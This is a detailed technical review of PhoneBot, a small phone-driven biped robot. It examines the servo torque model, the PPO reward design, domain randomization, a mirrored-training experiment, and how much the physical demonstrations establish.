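Many simulations ignore how a servo's maximum torque depends on its speed. The simplest let a servo supply any torque at any speed, and slightly better ones set a fixed maximum. *OmniXtreme* (2026), a paper on fast humanoid movements, attributes a significant gap between simulated and real behaviour to the fixed maximum. Large robots often have enough spare torque to walk normally despite the error. Singh and Makhabel argue that small robots do not, because the servos in their 25 cm biped, MicroDuck, work close to their limit whenever it walks.

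### From a target angle to a torque

The simulator adds the policy's offset for each joint to the joint's normal standing angle and keeps the result within the joint's limits. It also adds an error of up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) that stays the same for a whole attempt, like the error from a servo mounted slightly crooked.

The simulated servo then behaves like a spring and a damper:

torque = 4.0 × (target − angle) − 0.162 × speed

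with torque in newton-metres, angles in radians and speed in rad/s. The spring pulls harder the further the joint is from its target, and the damper resists movement, like the closer on a heavy door. The 4.0 comes from a setting of 600 in the servo's own controller, close to the factory value of 640, divided by a conversion factor of 150. The team set the controller's damping to zero. The 0.162 stands for a resistance that remains anyway, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ToddlerBot*, noticed in servos of the same family whenever the power was on.

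A policy that can command only angles has to push by setting a target the joint will not reach. For example, to get 0.8 N·m from a motionless knee, it must set the target 0.2 radians (11 degrees) beyond the knee's position.

The model then caps the torque. When a servo is speeding up a joint, the cap is 0.93 N·m at speeds up to 2 rad/s, then falls linearly above that, reaching 0.08 N·m at 5.97 rad/s.

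Suppose a joint is 0.3 radians short of its target and turning towards it at 4 rad/s. The spring and damper give a torque of 4.0 × 0.3 − 0.162 × 4, or about 0.55 N·m. The limit at that speed is 0.93 − 0.85 × (4 − 2) / (5.97 − 2), or about 0.50 N·m, so the joint gets 0.50 N·m.

That shortfall is only a tenth, but it grows quickly. When a joint is 0.5 radians short of its target and turning at 5 rad/s, the commanded torque is 1.19 N·m, but the model allows only 0.29. A simulator with a fixed maximum of 1.4 N·m, the servo's rated stall torque, would have supplied the full 1.19, about four times as much.

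The joints can reach these speeds in ordinary walking. Hou and colleagues had the robot take 1.5 full strides a second in one test. At that rate, a joint that swings smoothly by 12 degrees either side of its middle position already reaches 2 rad/s halfway through the swing.

Braking has a separate limit of 1.4 N·m at every speed. Friction in the gears opposes the motor when it drives a joint but helps it slow the joint down. This friction also makes a servo feel stiffer to someone pushing against it than its strength would suggest. If the gears pass on 58% of the motor's torque, turning them backwards takes an outside torque 1/0.58 times the motor's, so the servo can resist 1/0.58², or about 3, times the torque it can deliver. The model therefore triples the spring's stiffness whenever a joint accelerates away from its target.

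MuJoCo also subtracts 0.069 N·m of friction from the torque at a moving joint. The bent knee described earlier needed about 0.9 N·m to keep the leg from folding. The modelled knee can hold that position, because friction and the higher braking limit both help. But it can't straighten the leg, because friction reduces the available torque from 0.93 N·m to 0.86 N·m.

The last part of the model is backlash, the play between gear teeth. A loaded joint settles against one side of the gap, so the reported angle is slightly wrong:

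reported angle = true angle + ½ × b × tanh(torque / 0.1)

Here b is the width of the gap, between 0.02 and 0.1 radians, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Once the torque passes about 0.2 N·m in either direction, the error is close to half the gap. For the widest gap, the error is nearly 3 degrees, or more than a centimetre at the end of a 25 cm leg.

This changes only the joint angle the policy receives. The simulated leg itself has no slack. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on robot hands, models the slack as well, with a dead zone in which a small effort by the motor moves nothing.

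### Where the numbers come from

The modelled peak of 0.93 N·m is two thirds of the servo's rated stall torque. ROBOTIS explains most of the difference in its manual. The stall rating is a momentary maximum, while the manual's performance graph comes from a test with a gradually increasing load, which generally gives a lower maximum. ROBOTIS says real performance will usually be closer to the graph.

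The two figures are also consistent, because a straight line from 1.4 N·m at rest to zero at 5.97 rad/s passes through 0.93 N·m at 2 rad/s, the point where the model's limit starts to fall. The model roughly follows that ideal line but caps torque at 0.93 N·m below 2 rad/s.

Hou and colleagues took the design of the model from ToddlerBot, a larger and more expensive small humanoid built at Stanford. ToddlerBot's arms use the 2XL430, the double version of PhoneBot's servo, and the published values are nearly the same:

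| Property | PhoneBot's XL430 | ToddlerBot's 2XL430 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak torque when speeding up | 0.93 N·m | 0.94 N·m |
| Speed at which the limit starts to fall | 2.0 rad/s | 2.0 rad/s |
| Top speed | 5.97 rad/s | 5.97 rad/s |
| Torque left at top speed | 0.08 N·m | 0.10 N·m |
| Braking torque | 1.4 N·m | 1.4 N·m |
| Damping with the power on | 0.162 N·m·s/rad | 0.161 N·m·s/rad |
| Friction | 0.069 N·m | 0.078 N·m |

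The PhoneBot paper describes no motor measurements and does not explain the small differences. Shi and colleagues measured their motors by turning each one from outside at steady speeds and recording its resistance with a torque sensor. They then commanded the servos to swing back and forth at a changing rate, and adjusted nine parameters until the simulated movement matched the recording to within 1.3 degrees on average. Servos of the same model were almost identical, and policies worked on a second ToddlerBot without new measurements. This makes it reasonable for PhoneBot to borrow the values and use one set for all thirteen joints. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) similarly applies measurements of a single servo to all 16 in a robot hand.

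ToddlerBot's motor model builds in turn on the one for a two-legged robot character from Disney. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the falling torque limit and the backlash formula that PhoneBot uses. Shi and colleagues added the separate limit for braking.

PhoneBot's backlash range starts at 0.02 radians and is much wider than either predecessor's. Disney's robot has gaps of 0.002 to 0.015 radians, and Shi and colleagues report about 0.25 degrees (0.004 radians) of play in their motors. PhoneBot's plastic gears may be looser, or the team may have wanted a generous safety margin.

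The model leaves out two effects that other groups have found to matter. One is that friction grows with the load on the gears. *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues, 2024) compared MuJoCo's simple friction model with more detailed versions on two stronger servos from ROBOTIS. The best versions cut the error in simulated movement by factors of 2.0 and 2.9. PhoneBot's tripled stiffness imitates part of this effect, but its modelled friction stays the same under any load.

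The other is heat. *NeuralActuator* (2026) lists thermal drift among the reasons a cheap servo's torque can depend on its recent use. ToddlerBot fell more often as its motors warmed up during a long walking test, and Shi and colleagues blame the heat for taking the robot outside its training conditions. PhoneBot's servos are cheaper and have plastic cases, so heat may well affect them in the same way.

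### How the policy improves

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and adjusting the policy. MicroDuck's training was similar in scale to PhoneBot's, with about 491 million intervals compared with half a billion. In each of MicroDuck's 5,000 rounds, 4,096 simulated robots walked for 24 intervals, or about half a second, and produced 98,304 examples of an action and its result. MicroDuck's training took about two hours on a single graphics card. Hou and colleagues do not give PhoneBot's training time.

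The program has to work out which actions help the robot earn reward. A robot may be falling because of a mistake it made half a second earlier, and a good step may earn little if the robot was already tipping over. PPO therefore trains two networks. The actor is the policy, which chooses the joint targets. The critic estimates how much reward the robot will collect from its current situation onwards. The advantage of an action is the reward it leads to minus the critic's estimate. The program makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

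The estimates from one batch are rough, and a large change could ruin a gait that already works. PPO limits the change by maximizing, on average over the batch, the smaller of two numbers:

r × A and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A

A is the advantage, and r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. "Clip" means that any r below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and any r above 1.2 counts as 1.2. With an advantage of 2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the result from 2 to 2.4. Raising r to 1.5 still gives 2.4, so going above 1.2 brings no further gain until the program has collected new experience. Singh and Makhabel, Shi and colleagues, and Grandia and colleagues all use this 20% margin.

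PhoneBot's actor receives the 52 numbers described earlier, all of which are available on the real robot. The simulator adds random noise to the sensor readings among them, because real sensors are noisy. The critic receives 120 numbers. The extra 68 include noise-free copies of the sensor readings, the body's true speed and height, the force in each motor, and each foot's speed, contact with the floor and time in the air.

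PhoneBot has no sensors in its feet, so it can't measure whether a foot has landed. This information is available in the simulator, and giving it to the critic makes the critic's estimates more accurate, so training more reliably discourages the action that caused a stumble. The real robot doesn't need the information, because only the actor runs on the phone and the critic is used only during training.

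### What the walking policy earns and pays

In training, the program gives the robot random commands to move forwards, backwards or sideways at up to 0.5 metres per second and to turn at up to 1 radian per second. One command in ten is to stand still. The floor is always flat.

The maximum reward for turning at the commanded rate is 4 per interval, the same as for matching the commanded speed. The constant σ in the formula given earlier is 0.1, so a robot whose speed is off by 0.1 metres per second receives 3.6, and one that is off by 0.3 receives 1.6. A robot that stands still when commanded to walk at full speed receives only 0.3.

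With these terms alone, the policy might shuffle along without lifting its feet. Grandia and colleagues saw rapid shuffling when they trained their robot mainly to match a commanded speed. PhoneBot's reward has about ten terms for the feet. They reward following the two leg clocks and keeping each foot in the air for more than 0.2 seconds, and they penalise a swinging foot that does not rise to 3 cm. The penalty for a foot sliding on the floor is 10 times the square of its speed, or 0.4 per interval at 0.2 metres per second.

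Three more terms penalize torque to reduce the load on the motors. Two apply to torque in general, and the third applies only to a joint using more than 80% of the torque available at its current speed. For a knee that straightens slowly while pushing with 0.9 N·m, the three penalties total about 0.26 per interval, half the reward for staying up. This should favour straighter legs, which need less torque. Other penalties discourage abrupt changes to the joint targets.

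The remaining large group of penalties keeps the joints near the normal standing pose. The penalty grows with the square of a joint's distance from that pose and is halved for the hip pitch, knee and ankle joints, which have to move in every step. Bending a knee half a radian from the pose adds a penalty of about 0.19. Moving a hip sideways by the same angle adds 0.38, plus another 0.5 unless the robot is commanded to walk sideways.

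The team chose the reward weights by hand, and the paper reports no tests with individual terms removed. Several terms overlap, so it is hard to know which ones the robot needs. The team also added mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data, which keeps the policy from favouring one leg.

### Standing up and aiming the camera

The policies for standing up and aiming the camera use the same servo model and the same 13 outputs as walking, but different rewards.

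The standing-up policy starts from a sitting or face-down position and has to raise the body to its normal standing height of 28.2 cm. The reward term with the largest weight, 7.5, depends on the remaining distance to that height. Other terms reward moving upwards and being upright. Having the joints in the standing pose adds at most 0.02. Hou and colleagues kept this small so that a robot lying on the floor would not get much reward just for arranging its legs correctly. As the robot gets close to standing, the penalty for abrupt changes rises to five times its initial level, and a penalty for sliding feet is added. The policy can therefore use rough movements on the floor but has to move more smoothly once the robot is up.

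The heading policy, which aims the camera, receives the remaining horizontal angle as a sine and a cosine. These change smoothly when a person walks behind the robot, whereas a plain angle would jump from 180 to −180 degrees.

The robot starts stepping to turn its feet when the angle between the target and the direction its hips are facing reaches 55 degrees, and stops when the angle falls to 30. Someone just inside 30 degrees can therefore move another 25 before the feet have to move again, whereas a single threshold could make the robot start and stop repeatedly when a person stood near that angle. The torso joint could turn 90 degrees, so the 55-degree threshold also leaves it some room to turn further.

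The robot receives a reward of up to 3.5 per interval for aiming correctly in both directions, and up to 2 more for facing its hips toward the target. While stepping, it receives a penalty of 0.5 per interval and misses a reward of up to 4 for keeping still, but it gets the same rewards for lifting its feet as in walking.

### Varying the simulated robot

No servo matches the model exactly, so Hou and colleagues used domain randomization: they gave the simulated robot slightly different properties in each attempt. The mounting error and the backlash vary in this way. So do the motor values:

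- Stiffness varies from 70% to 130% of its normal value.
- The torque limits, including the one for braking, vary from 75% to 110%.
- The top speed, the speed at which torque starts to fall and the powered-on damping vary from 90% to 110%.
- The extra stiffness under outside loads varies from half to one and a half times its normal value.

The policy doesn't receive these values, so it has to learn a gait that works across the whole range. Peak torque varies between 0.70 and 1.02 N·m, a range skewed towards weak motors. This is sensible because a robot that has learned to walk with weak motors can usually manage with stronger ones.

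When a draining battery lowers the supply from 11.1 to 9 volts, the XL430's rated stall torque falls by 29% and its top speed by 18%. In simulation, torque falls by up to 25%, which covers most of that loss, but top speed falls by only 10%. If the servos run directly from the three-cell battery that ROBOTIS recommends, their real top speed drops below the lowest simulated in training at roughly 9.9 volts. A builder could avoid this by recharging before then or by retraining with a wider range.

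Battery voltage also dips briefly when several motors pull at once. The MicroDuck simulation includes this effect, which can lower a joint's peak torque by 19%, from 0.96 to 0.78 N·m. PhoneBot's model treats each joint separately, so it leaves out this dip. Even MicroDuck's lower figure is well above the 0.60 N·m that Singh and Makhabel quote as the servo's stall torque at the same voltage, so their simulated motors may be too strong.

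The PhoneBot paper gives ranges of variation only for the joints. Hou and colleagues mention random pushes without giving their size, and list no variation in the robot's weight or the grip of the floor. MicroDuck's training varied its weight by 5% either way. The same margin on PhoneBot would be 90 grams, probably enough to cover the difference between a light phone and a heavy one. Varying the weight matters for a robot meant to work with any phone, because the phone sits at the top, where extra weight affects balance most.

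Training MicroDuck without domain randomization lowered the reward by 22%. Singh and Makhabel measured this in simulation, so it does not show how much randomization helps on a real robot.

### Whether the motor model was necessary

Hou and colleagues give a physically sound argument that the torque model helps, but they report no policy trained without it, so they have not measured the benefit. The model was accurate enough for the policies to run on the physical robot, but a simpler one might have been too.

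Evidence from other robots makes that less likely. Grandia and colleagues recorded the torque in their robot's knees during a jump. The knees reached their torque limit during push-off, when the limit was falling rapidly as the joints sped up. That robot weighs 15.4 kg and has much stronger motors, but a jump is far more demanding than a walk.

*KlaskTron* (2026) comes closest to the missing test. It describes a motorized game platform whose motor model is a neural network trained on 12.5 minutes of recorded movement. Policies trained with this model worked on the real machine even without domain randomization, while policies that relied on randomization with idealized motors failed. This suggests that randomization can't make up for an inaccurate motor model, although a biped may respond differently because it has to balance and this machine doesn't.

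Another approach is to make the real motor behave like the simulated one. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) does this with a fast controller and tests it on robots including a walking humanoid. This would probably be hard on PhoneBot, because the XL430 can't control its current and has little torque to spare. A builder could more easily check the motor model against their own robot. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) presents a way to fit a motor model without a torque sensor, using only recorded joint positions, which PhoneBot's servos already report.

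The missing comparison would be easy to start. The team could train the same walking policy with ideal servos, using the same five seeds, and then run it in the simulation with torque limits. If it fell or walked badly, that would show that the motor model changes what the policy learns. Running both policies on the physical robot and counting falls would then show whether the difference matters outside the simulation.

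## The controlled experiment on mirrored training data

Some of the walking policies that Hou and colleagues trained without mirroring made the robot limp. The left foot stayed ahead of the right, and the right leg carried most of the load. This gait is poorly suited to weak servos, because one leg may reach its torque limit while the other has torque to spare.

### How a symmetric robot learns to limp

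PhoneBot's legs are mirror images and the walking reward is the same for both, so limping on the right leg scores exactly as much as limping on the left, and chance determines which limp develops. Early in training, the robot might do slightly better with its left foot in front. The program then makes that movement more likely, so the robot practises it more and gets better at supporting itself on the right leg. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* that further training tends to magnify such a difference.

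The limp is then hard to unlearn. To walk evenly, the robot would have to put its weight on the left leg, which it has had little practice using, so its first attempts mostly end in a stumble and earn less reward than limping. Because PPO changes the policy only a little at a time, the robot can keep limping even if walking evenly would eventually earn more. Engineers call this a local optimum, meaning a solution that is better than any similar one but not the best available.

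Other robots have the same problem. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, used ordinary PPO to train a four-legged robot to stand and turn on its hind legs. All three runs produced a gait with one foot ahead of the other: the right foot in two runs and the left in the third. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) reports that a humanoid's learned gait was less symmetric than human walking at every speed tested, especially at low speeds.

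Hou and colleagues connect the limp with limited torque, but a larger humanoid can also walk unevenly. In *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated Unitree's G1 humanoid. When trained without any symmetry, it took 13 cm steps with one foot and 25 cm steps with the other.

### Making a mirrored copy

The technical name for training on mirrored copies is sagittal mirroring. Suppose the robot receives a command to move forwards at 0.3 metres per second and left at 0.1, while turning left at 0.5 radians per second. In the copy, the command is to move forwards at 0.3 and right at 0.1, while turning right at 0.5. The program makes matching changes to the rest of the data:

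| Data | Change in the copy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Sideways speed and turn rate change sign | (0.3, 0.1, 0.5) becomes (0.3, −0.1, −0.5) |
| Direction of gravity | The sideways part changes sign | A lean to the left becomes a lean to the right |
| Rate of rotation | Roll and yaw change sign, pitch does not | Tipping forwards stays the same |
| Leg joints | The legs swap data and every sign changes | A right knee at 0.4 radians becomes a left knee at −0.4 |
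| Torso joint | The sign changes | A turn to the left becomes a turn to the right |
| Leg clocks | The legs swap clocks | The right leg's place in its stride becomes the left's |

The joint angles change sign because of how the design files define them. The right hip's pitch range runs from −90 to 123 degrees and the left's from −123 to 90, although both thighs swing 123 degrees forwards. Likewise, a right knee at 0.4 radians and a left knee at −0.4 are bent equally in the same direction. The 13 outputs follow the same rules as the joint angles. Anyone who changes the leg design would have to check these signs, because a mistake would teach the policy to bend a joint the wrong way.

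The copy is valid because a mirrored robot making the mirrored movement on a flat floor would earn the same reward. If random variation in training gives the simulated robot a weak left knee, the copy describes a robot with a weak right knee, which is just as likely.

PPO also divides by the probability that the old policy would choose each action. A limping policy might almost never choose the mirrored action, and Mittal and colleagues found that dividing by such a small probability made training unstable. They recommend using the original action's probability instead. Hou and colleagues appear to do this, since they mirror the policy's bell curves along with the action, which gives the copy the same probability as the original.

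### Why only the actor learns from the copies

The critic, which estimates future reward during training, receives some readings measured against fixed directions in the simulated world. To mirror these, the program needs the direction the robot is facing, which isn't among the critic's 120 inputs. For example, rotation about the world's east–west axis is pitch for a robot facing north, so its sign stays the same when mirrored, but it is roll for a robot facing east, so its sign changes.

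The program therefore trains the critic on real movements only. It calculates each action's advantage from the real movement and gives the mirrored copy the same advantage. The actor then learns from both the real and mirrored movements.

Leaving the critic's data unmirrored probably reduces performance slightly. When Nie and colleagues built symmetry into the actor alone, the G1's average speed error was 11.1 cm per second, compared with 9.9 when they included the critic and 16.4 with neither. *Beyond Topology* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated four-legged robot with one disabled joint. A symmetric actor raised the average reward from 5.6 to 8.1, and adding a symmetric critic raised it to 8.5. This study's symmetric networks also encode how the joints connect, so symmetry may not account for the whole gain. In both studies, the symmetric actor provided most of the improvement.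 The PhoneBot team could probably mirror the critic's data too if they expressed every reading relative to the robot's body.

### Ten training runs

Hou and colleagues trained the walking policy with and without mirroring, using five random seeds for each version. Both versions used the same simulated robot, flat floor, inputs and reward. At regular points in training, the team tested the current policy in 256 simulated environments. Their graphs cover the first 150 million intervals and show the average of the five seeds, with a band of one standard deviation on either side.

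With mirroring, the total reward rose earlier, reached a higher level and varied less between seeds. The robot learned to follow speed and turning commands sooner and fell less often. It also kept its soles flatter, slid its feet less and stayed closer to its normal standing pose. Foot lifting varied widely between seeds in the version without mirroring, and that version produced the foot-dragging policies mentioned earlier. With mirroring, the robot quickly learned to lift its feet in all five runs.

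Early in training, mirroring did worse on one measure, the penalty for abrupt changes in joint targets. The mirrored policies had a larger penalty than the others at first but a smaller one by the end. The early penalty may have been larger because the mirrored policies were already taking proper steps while some of the others were still shuffling.

Five runs can show a large difference in average performance, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be nearly three times the measured one. A similar experiment makes the narrower band more believable. Wei and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, also using five seeds per version, and tested it on a figure-of-eight course. Mirrored data raised the average total reward from 13.3 to 14.5 and cut the standard deviation from 1.9 to 0.5.

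Mirrored data does not always make training steadier. Su and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to push open doors that swung to either side. Ordinary PPO succeeded in 61% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points across three seeds. With mirrored data, the average was 50% and the standard deviation was 37 points. Mirrored data led to higher training rewards, but it did not make learning noticeably faster in three of their four tasks.

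### How even the gait became

Hou and colleagues then measured how evenly the trained policies used the two legs. They had each policy walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second for 20 seconds in simulation and discarded the first second. They ran the test twice, swapping the starting positions of the two leg clocks.

| Average of five seeds | Without mirroring | With mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-angle error | 0.254 radians (14.6°) | 0.003 radians (0.2°) |
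| Torque imbalance between the legs | 0.205 | 0.034 |
| Mechanical-power imbalance between the legs | 0.339 | 0.040 |

These policies had trained for 500 million intervals according to the paper's text, or about 450 million according to the figure caption. The discrepancy would matter only if the team had tested the two versions at different points in training. Both numbers are at least three times the length of the published learning curves, so the uneven gait did not disappear with more training.

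Hou and colleagues do not give the formula for the torque imbalance. If they divided the difference between the two legs' torques by the average, 0.205 means that one leg exerted about 23% more torque than the other. If they divided by the sum, it means about 52% more. Mirroring reduced the difference to 3% or 7%, respectively.

The joint-angle result is the most dramatic but also the least surprising. It compares the first run with a mirror image of the second, so it measures whether the policy responds to mirrored situations with mirrored movements, which is almost exactly what the mirrored data trains it to do. A low error doesn't rule out a limp, because a policy that limped on the left leg in one run and on the right in the other would score perfectly.

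The torque and power figures are better evidence against a limp because they compare the two legs directly. This assumes the team calculated them separately for each run, which the paper does not specify. If the team pooled the two runs, opposite limps would cancel out.

An even gait doesn't necessarily take less effort. In Su and colleagues' turning task, mirrored data made the movements more even but used about 7% more energy for the distance covered than ordinary PPO. PhoneBot's published curves leave out the torque penalties, and its imbalance figures don't measure total effort, so it's unclear from them whether mirroring reduced the servos' total effort or only spread it more evenly.

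### Whether extra data explains the gain

The faster and steadier learning is more informative than the symmetry figures, because mirroring doesn't directly teach the robot to follow a command or stay upright. But mirroring also gives the actor two examples for every simulated interval, which *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) describes as twice as much information to learn from. Some of the improvement could come from this extra data in each update.

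The PhoneBot team could check this by doubling the number of simulated robots in the version without mirroring, so that both actors learn from the same number of examples. If the version with mirroring still performed better, the extra examples could not fully explain its advantage.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoided the problem by replacing examples instead of adding them. Their program mirrored each example with a probability of one half, so the total stayed the same. A simulated G1 learned to walk after 13 minutes of experience instead of 21, and another humanoid, the Booster T1, after 13 instead of 18. Mirroring helped more when the joints held their target angles less stiffly, cutting the G1's time from 49 minutes to 22. The robot learned to walk within the 83-minute limit in all four runs with mirroring, compared with four out of seven without it.

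Bohlinger and Peters used a different training algorithm and only a few seeds, so their numbers don't apply directly to PhoneBot. But their experiment shows that mirrored examples can speed up learning even when the total amount of training data stays the same. Extra data therefore probably doesn't explain all of PhoneBot's improvement.

The hand-chosen reward weights may also have biased the comparison. If the team set them with mirroring on, the version without mirroring might have done better with weights chosen for it.

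Mirroring requires little extra computation for PhoneBot because its policy has only 52 inputs. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, which used a similarly simple network, mirrored data increased the projected training time from 3.0 to 3.4 hours. *SSR* (2026) explains that mirroring requires more computation for a policy with a camera and a memory, since the program has to process every mirrored image as well.

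### Results on real robots

Hou and colleagues ran the symmetry test with sensor noise, delays, backlash, pushes and random variation switched off. These conditions make it easier to isolate the effect of training, but a real robot never operates under them. The team did not compare the two versions on the physical PhoneBot.

Su and colleagues did compare policies trained with and without mirrored data, using their four-legged robot standing on its hind legs. The ordinary policy could turn without falling in simulation but failed on the real robot. The policy trained on mirrored data succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

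Mittal and colleagues also found that mirroring helped on hardware, in a task where a four-legged robot had to climb onto boxes in front of and behind it. Policies trained without mirroring usually learned to climb in only one direction, so the robot turned around before climbing the other box. These fast turns often caused missteps on the real robot. Policies trained with mirrored data climbed in either direction and behaved more predictably, even though the robot's load and motor wear were uneven.

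The result was less favourable on a real G1. Wei and colleagues found that mirrored data reduced the robot's speed error in simulation from 0.395 to 0.374 metres per second. On the physical robot, the speed error was practically the same with mirrored data (0.191) as without it (0.185), and the turning error rose from 0.158 to 0.188 radians per second. They tested only one forward speed, with three trials per method, but the results suggest that a humanoid that walks better in simulation because of mirroring may not walk better on a real floor.

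### When enforced symmetry hurts

Training on mirrored data encourages a policy to treat left and right alike but does not guarantee it. Engineers can also build the rule into the network, so that a mirrored input always produces a mirrored output. Su and colleagues got their best simulation results this way. On the real robot, however, the policy with the built-in rule was more fragile when walking on two legs than the one trained on mirrored data. They attribute this to small differences between the robot's two sides, which a policy trained on mirrored data can adapt to.

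In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a strictly symmetric network passed a basic walking test with only two of five seeds. Their own network was just as strictly symmetric and passed with all five, so strict symmetry alone can't explain the three failures.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, explain how a small difference between the sides can cause a large error. Training estimates the value of each situation partly from the value of the next, so a mistake in one place spreads to others. The error in the final estimate can reach

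largest single-step error / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to reward one interval later. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 100 times the single-step error. In their tests, strict symmetry worked best on a simulated swimmer that was almost perfectly symmetric, but became unstable or failed on a robot arm where collisions and joint limits broke the symmetry. PhoneBot should be less exposed to this problem because its critic learns only from real movements.

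A strictly symmetric policy can also stop a robot from taking its first step. If the robot stands with both legs in the same position and its inputs stay the same when mirrored, the policy cannot determine which foot should move first. Su and colleagues solve this with a clock signal. PhoneBot's two leg clocks should have the same effect, because they are normally half a stride apart while the robot walks, so one leg is always due to move first.

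Another way to encourage symmetry is to penalize the policy whenever its responses to mirrored situations are not mirror images of each other. Mittal and colleagues found that policies trained on mirrored data learned faster and earned more reward than those trained with this penalty, contrary to an earlier study of animated characters. *Echo in the Steps* (2026) warns that the penalty alone can lead a humanoid to hop with both legs together, which is symmetric but not a walk. PhoneBot's rewards for following the leg clocks discourage hopping.

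Even a perfectly symmetric policy can drift to one side if the robot's weight is uneven. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReACT* with a G1 robot carrying a load in one hand. They gave its policy an estimate of the load's force so that it could compensate. PhoneBot's phone may be heavier on one side or sit slightly off-centre in the mount, and its policy receives no measurement of that imbalance. A builder can check for this imbalance by commanding the robot to walk straight and watching whether it always veers the same way.

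## What was shown on the physical robot

Hou and colleagues ran their trained policies on the physical PhoneBot and published photographs of three demonstrations, in which the robot walks, tracks a person with its camera, and gets up from lying face down to stand fully upright. The team also watched it walk while ARCore computed its position.

The paper devotes only one set of photographs and about three sentences to the physical robot's movements. Its experiments section covers the training runs in simulation and the measurements on four phones. Yet the team says in the abstract that the experiments demonstrate "reliable walking".

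### Walking

The photographs show that a policy trained entirely in simulation can make the real robot take steps, which is an achievement with weak servos. But Hou and colleagues do not say how far or how long the robot walked, how often it fell, which phone it carried, or which of the training runs produced its policy.

No measured speed is reported for the physical robot. The highest speed it was commanded to reach in simulation was 0.5 metres per second. In the symmetry test, it took 1.5 full strides a second at that command, so it would have needed steps of about 17 cm to reach that speed. Comfortable walking speed grows roughly with the square root of leg length, so the equivalent for an adult is a leisurely 0.9 metres per second. It is unknown whether the real servos can sustain 0.5 metres per second.

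Some press reports make the hardware evidence look stronger than it is. The team measured only how evenly the two legs shared the load, and only in simulation, but Monitor's *Robot, ki ga poganja star telefon za 50 evrov* (2026) says that mirrored training reduced the mechanical load on the robot. The picture at the top of Kardoudi's article is AI-generated, so it is not evidence that the robot walked.

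The trials with ARCore must have used one of the three newer phones, because the Honor 9 cannot run ARCore. If that phone was also controlling the legs, it was reading its motion sensors, running the walking policy and tracking its position at the same time. The processor measurements did not cover this combination.

Hou and colleagues judged by eye that the tracking stayed stable. An observer would notice if the estimated position suddenly jumped or the tracking stopped, but could easily miss a slow drift. A drift of 2% of the distance walked, for example, would put the estimated position off by 20 cm after 10 metres. That might not matter when crossing a room, but could make the robot miss a doorway. A tracking error would not directly make PhoneBot fall, because the walking policy does not use ARCore's position.

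### What one success can establish

A demonstration proves that something can happen. It says little about how often it happens, especially when the team chooses which attempt to photograph.

Suppose a robot gets up successfully in every one of n independent attempts. A common way to find the lowest plausible success rate is to ask which rate would produce such a perfect record only one time in twenty:

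lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot succeeds in its only attempt, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5%. The bound rises to 74% after ten successes in ten attempts, and to 90% after thirty in thirty. A robot that succeeds ten times in a row could therefore still have a failure rate of one in four.

The team calls PhoneBot reliable but gives no count of attempts and falls, so readers can't tell whether it falls once an hour or once a minute. That difference could decide whether a teacher can use the robot with a class of thirty. The team has probably walked PhoneBot far more often than the photographs show, and may have good reason for the claim.

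### Getting up from the floor

Standing up may be the most convincing of the three demonstrations, because it requires a lot of strength. PhoneBot has no arms, so it has to get its feet under its weight using only its legs. If its weight acts 8 cm behind the knees in a deep crouch, each knee must supply about 0.7 N·m with both legs sharing the load. In the team's motor model, a slowly moving knee has 0.86 N·m available to straighten the leg. That leaves a small margin, which would shrink as the battery ran down.

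Hou and colleagues trained the standing-up policy from sitting and face-down positions, but they show only the face-down case. They do not mention training the robot to get up from its back, so if it falls backwards, someone may need to turn it over or sit it up first.

The paper lists "fall recovery" among the robot's abilities, and Antipov also writes that PhoneBot can get up after a fall. The photographs start with the robot already on the floor. To recover from a real fall, the app also has to detect the fall, stop the walking policy and start the standing-up policy. Detection should be easy, since the direction of gravity shows which way the phone is lying. The paper does not say whether the app switches policies automatically or a person has to do it.

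A fall could also damage the phone, which forms the top of the robot and would fall the furthest. Hou and colleagues report no drop tests.

### From the camera to the feet

To follow a person, the app detects them in the camera image and converts their position into a horizontal and a vertical angle. The heading policy then moves the joints to reduce both angles, turning the torso first and stepping only if necessary.

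Suppose someone standing straight ahead of the robot walks around to its right and stops at 80 degrees. At first the robot keeps its camera on them by turning only its torso joint. Once they are 55 degrees from the direction its hips face, the robot starts taking steps to turn right, and it continues until that angle falls to 30 degrees. By then the hips have turned 50 degrees, and the torso is turned the other 30.

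The camera has to point up more steeply when the person is closer. If the camera is 45 cm above the floor and the person's face is at 1.6 metres, the angle is 21 degrees from 3 metres away and 37 degrees from 1.5 metres. PhoneBot can only point the camera up by leaning its body back, so filming a person should be easier from across the room. The app could also aim at the chest or hips, which need less tilt. Hou and colleagues do not say which part of the body it aims at.

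The robot may also have difficulty following a person who moves quickly. Someone who walks past 1 metre in front of it at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second moves across its view at about 80 degrees per second. If the camera stood still, they would go from the centre of its 70-degree view to the edge in less than half a second. The torso servo can turn fast enough to keep up, but the app must detect the person often enough to keep updating the servo's angle. Once the person leaves the picture, the app has no new angle to send, and the paper describes no way of searching for them.

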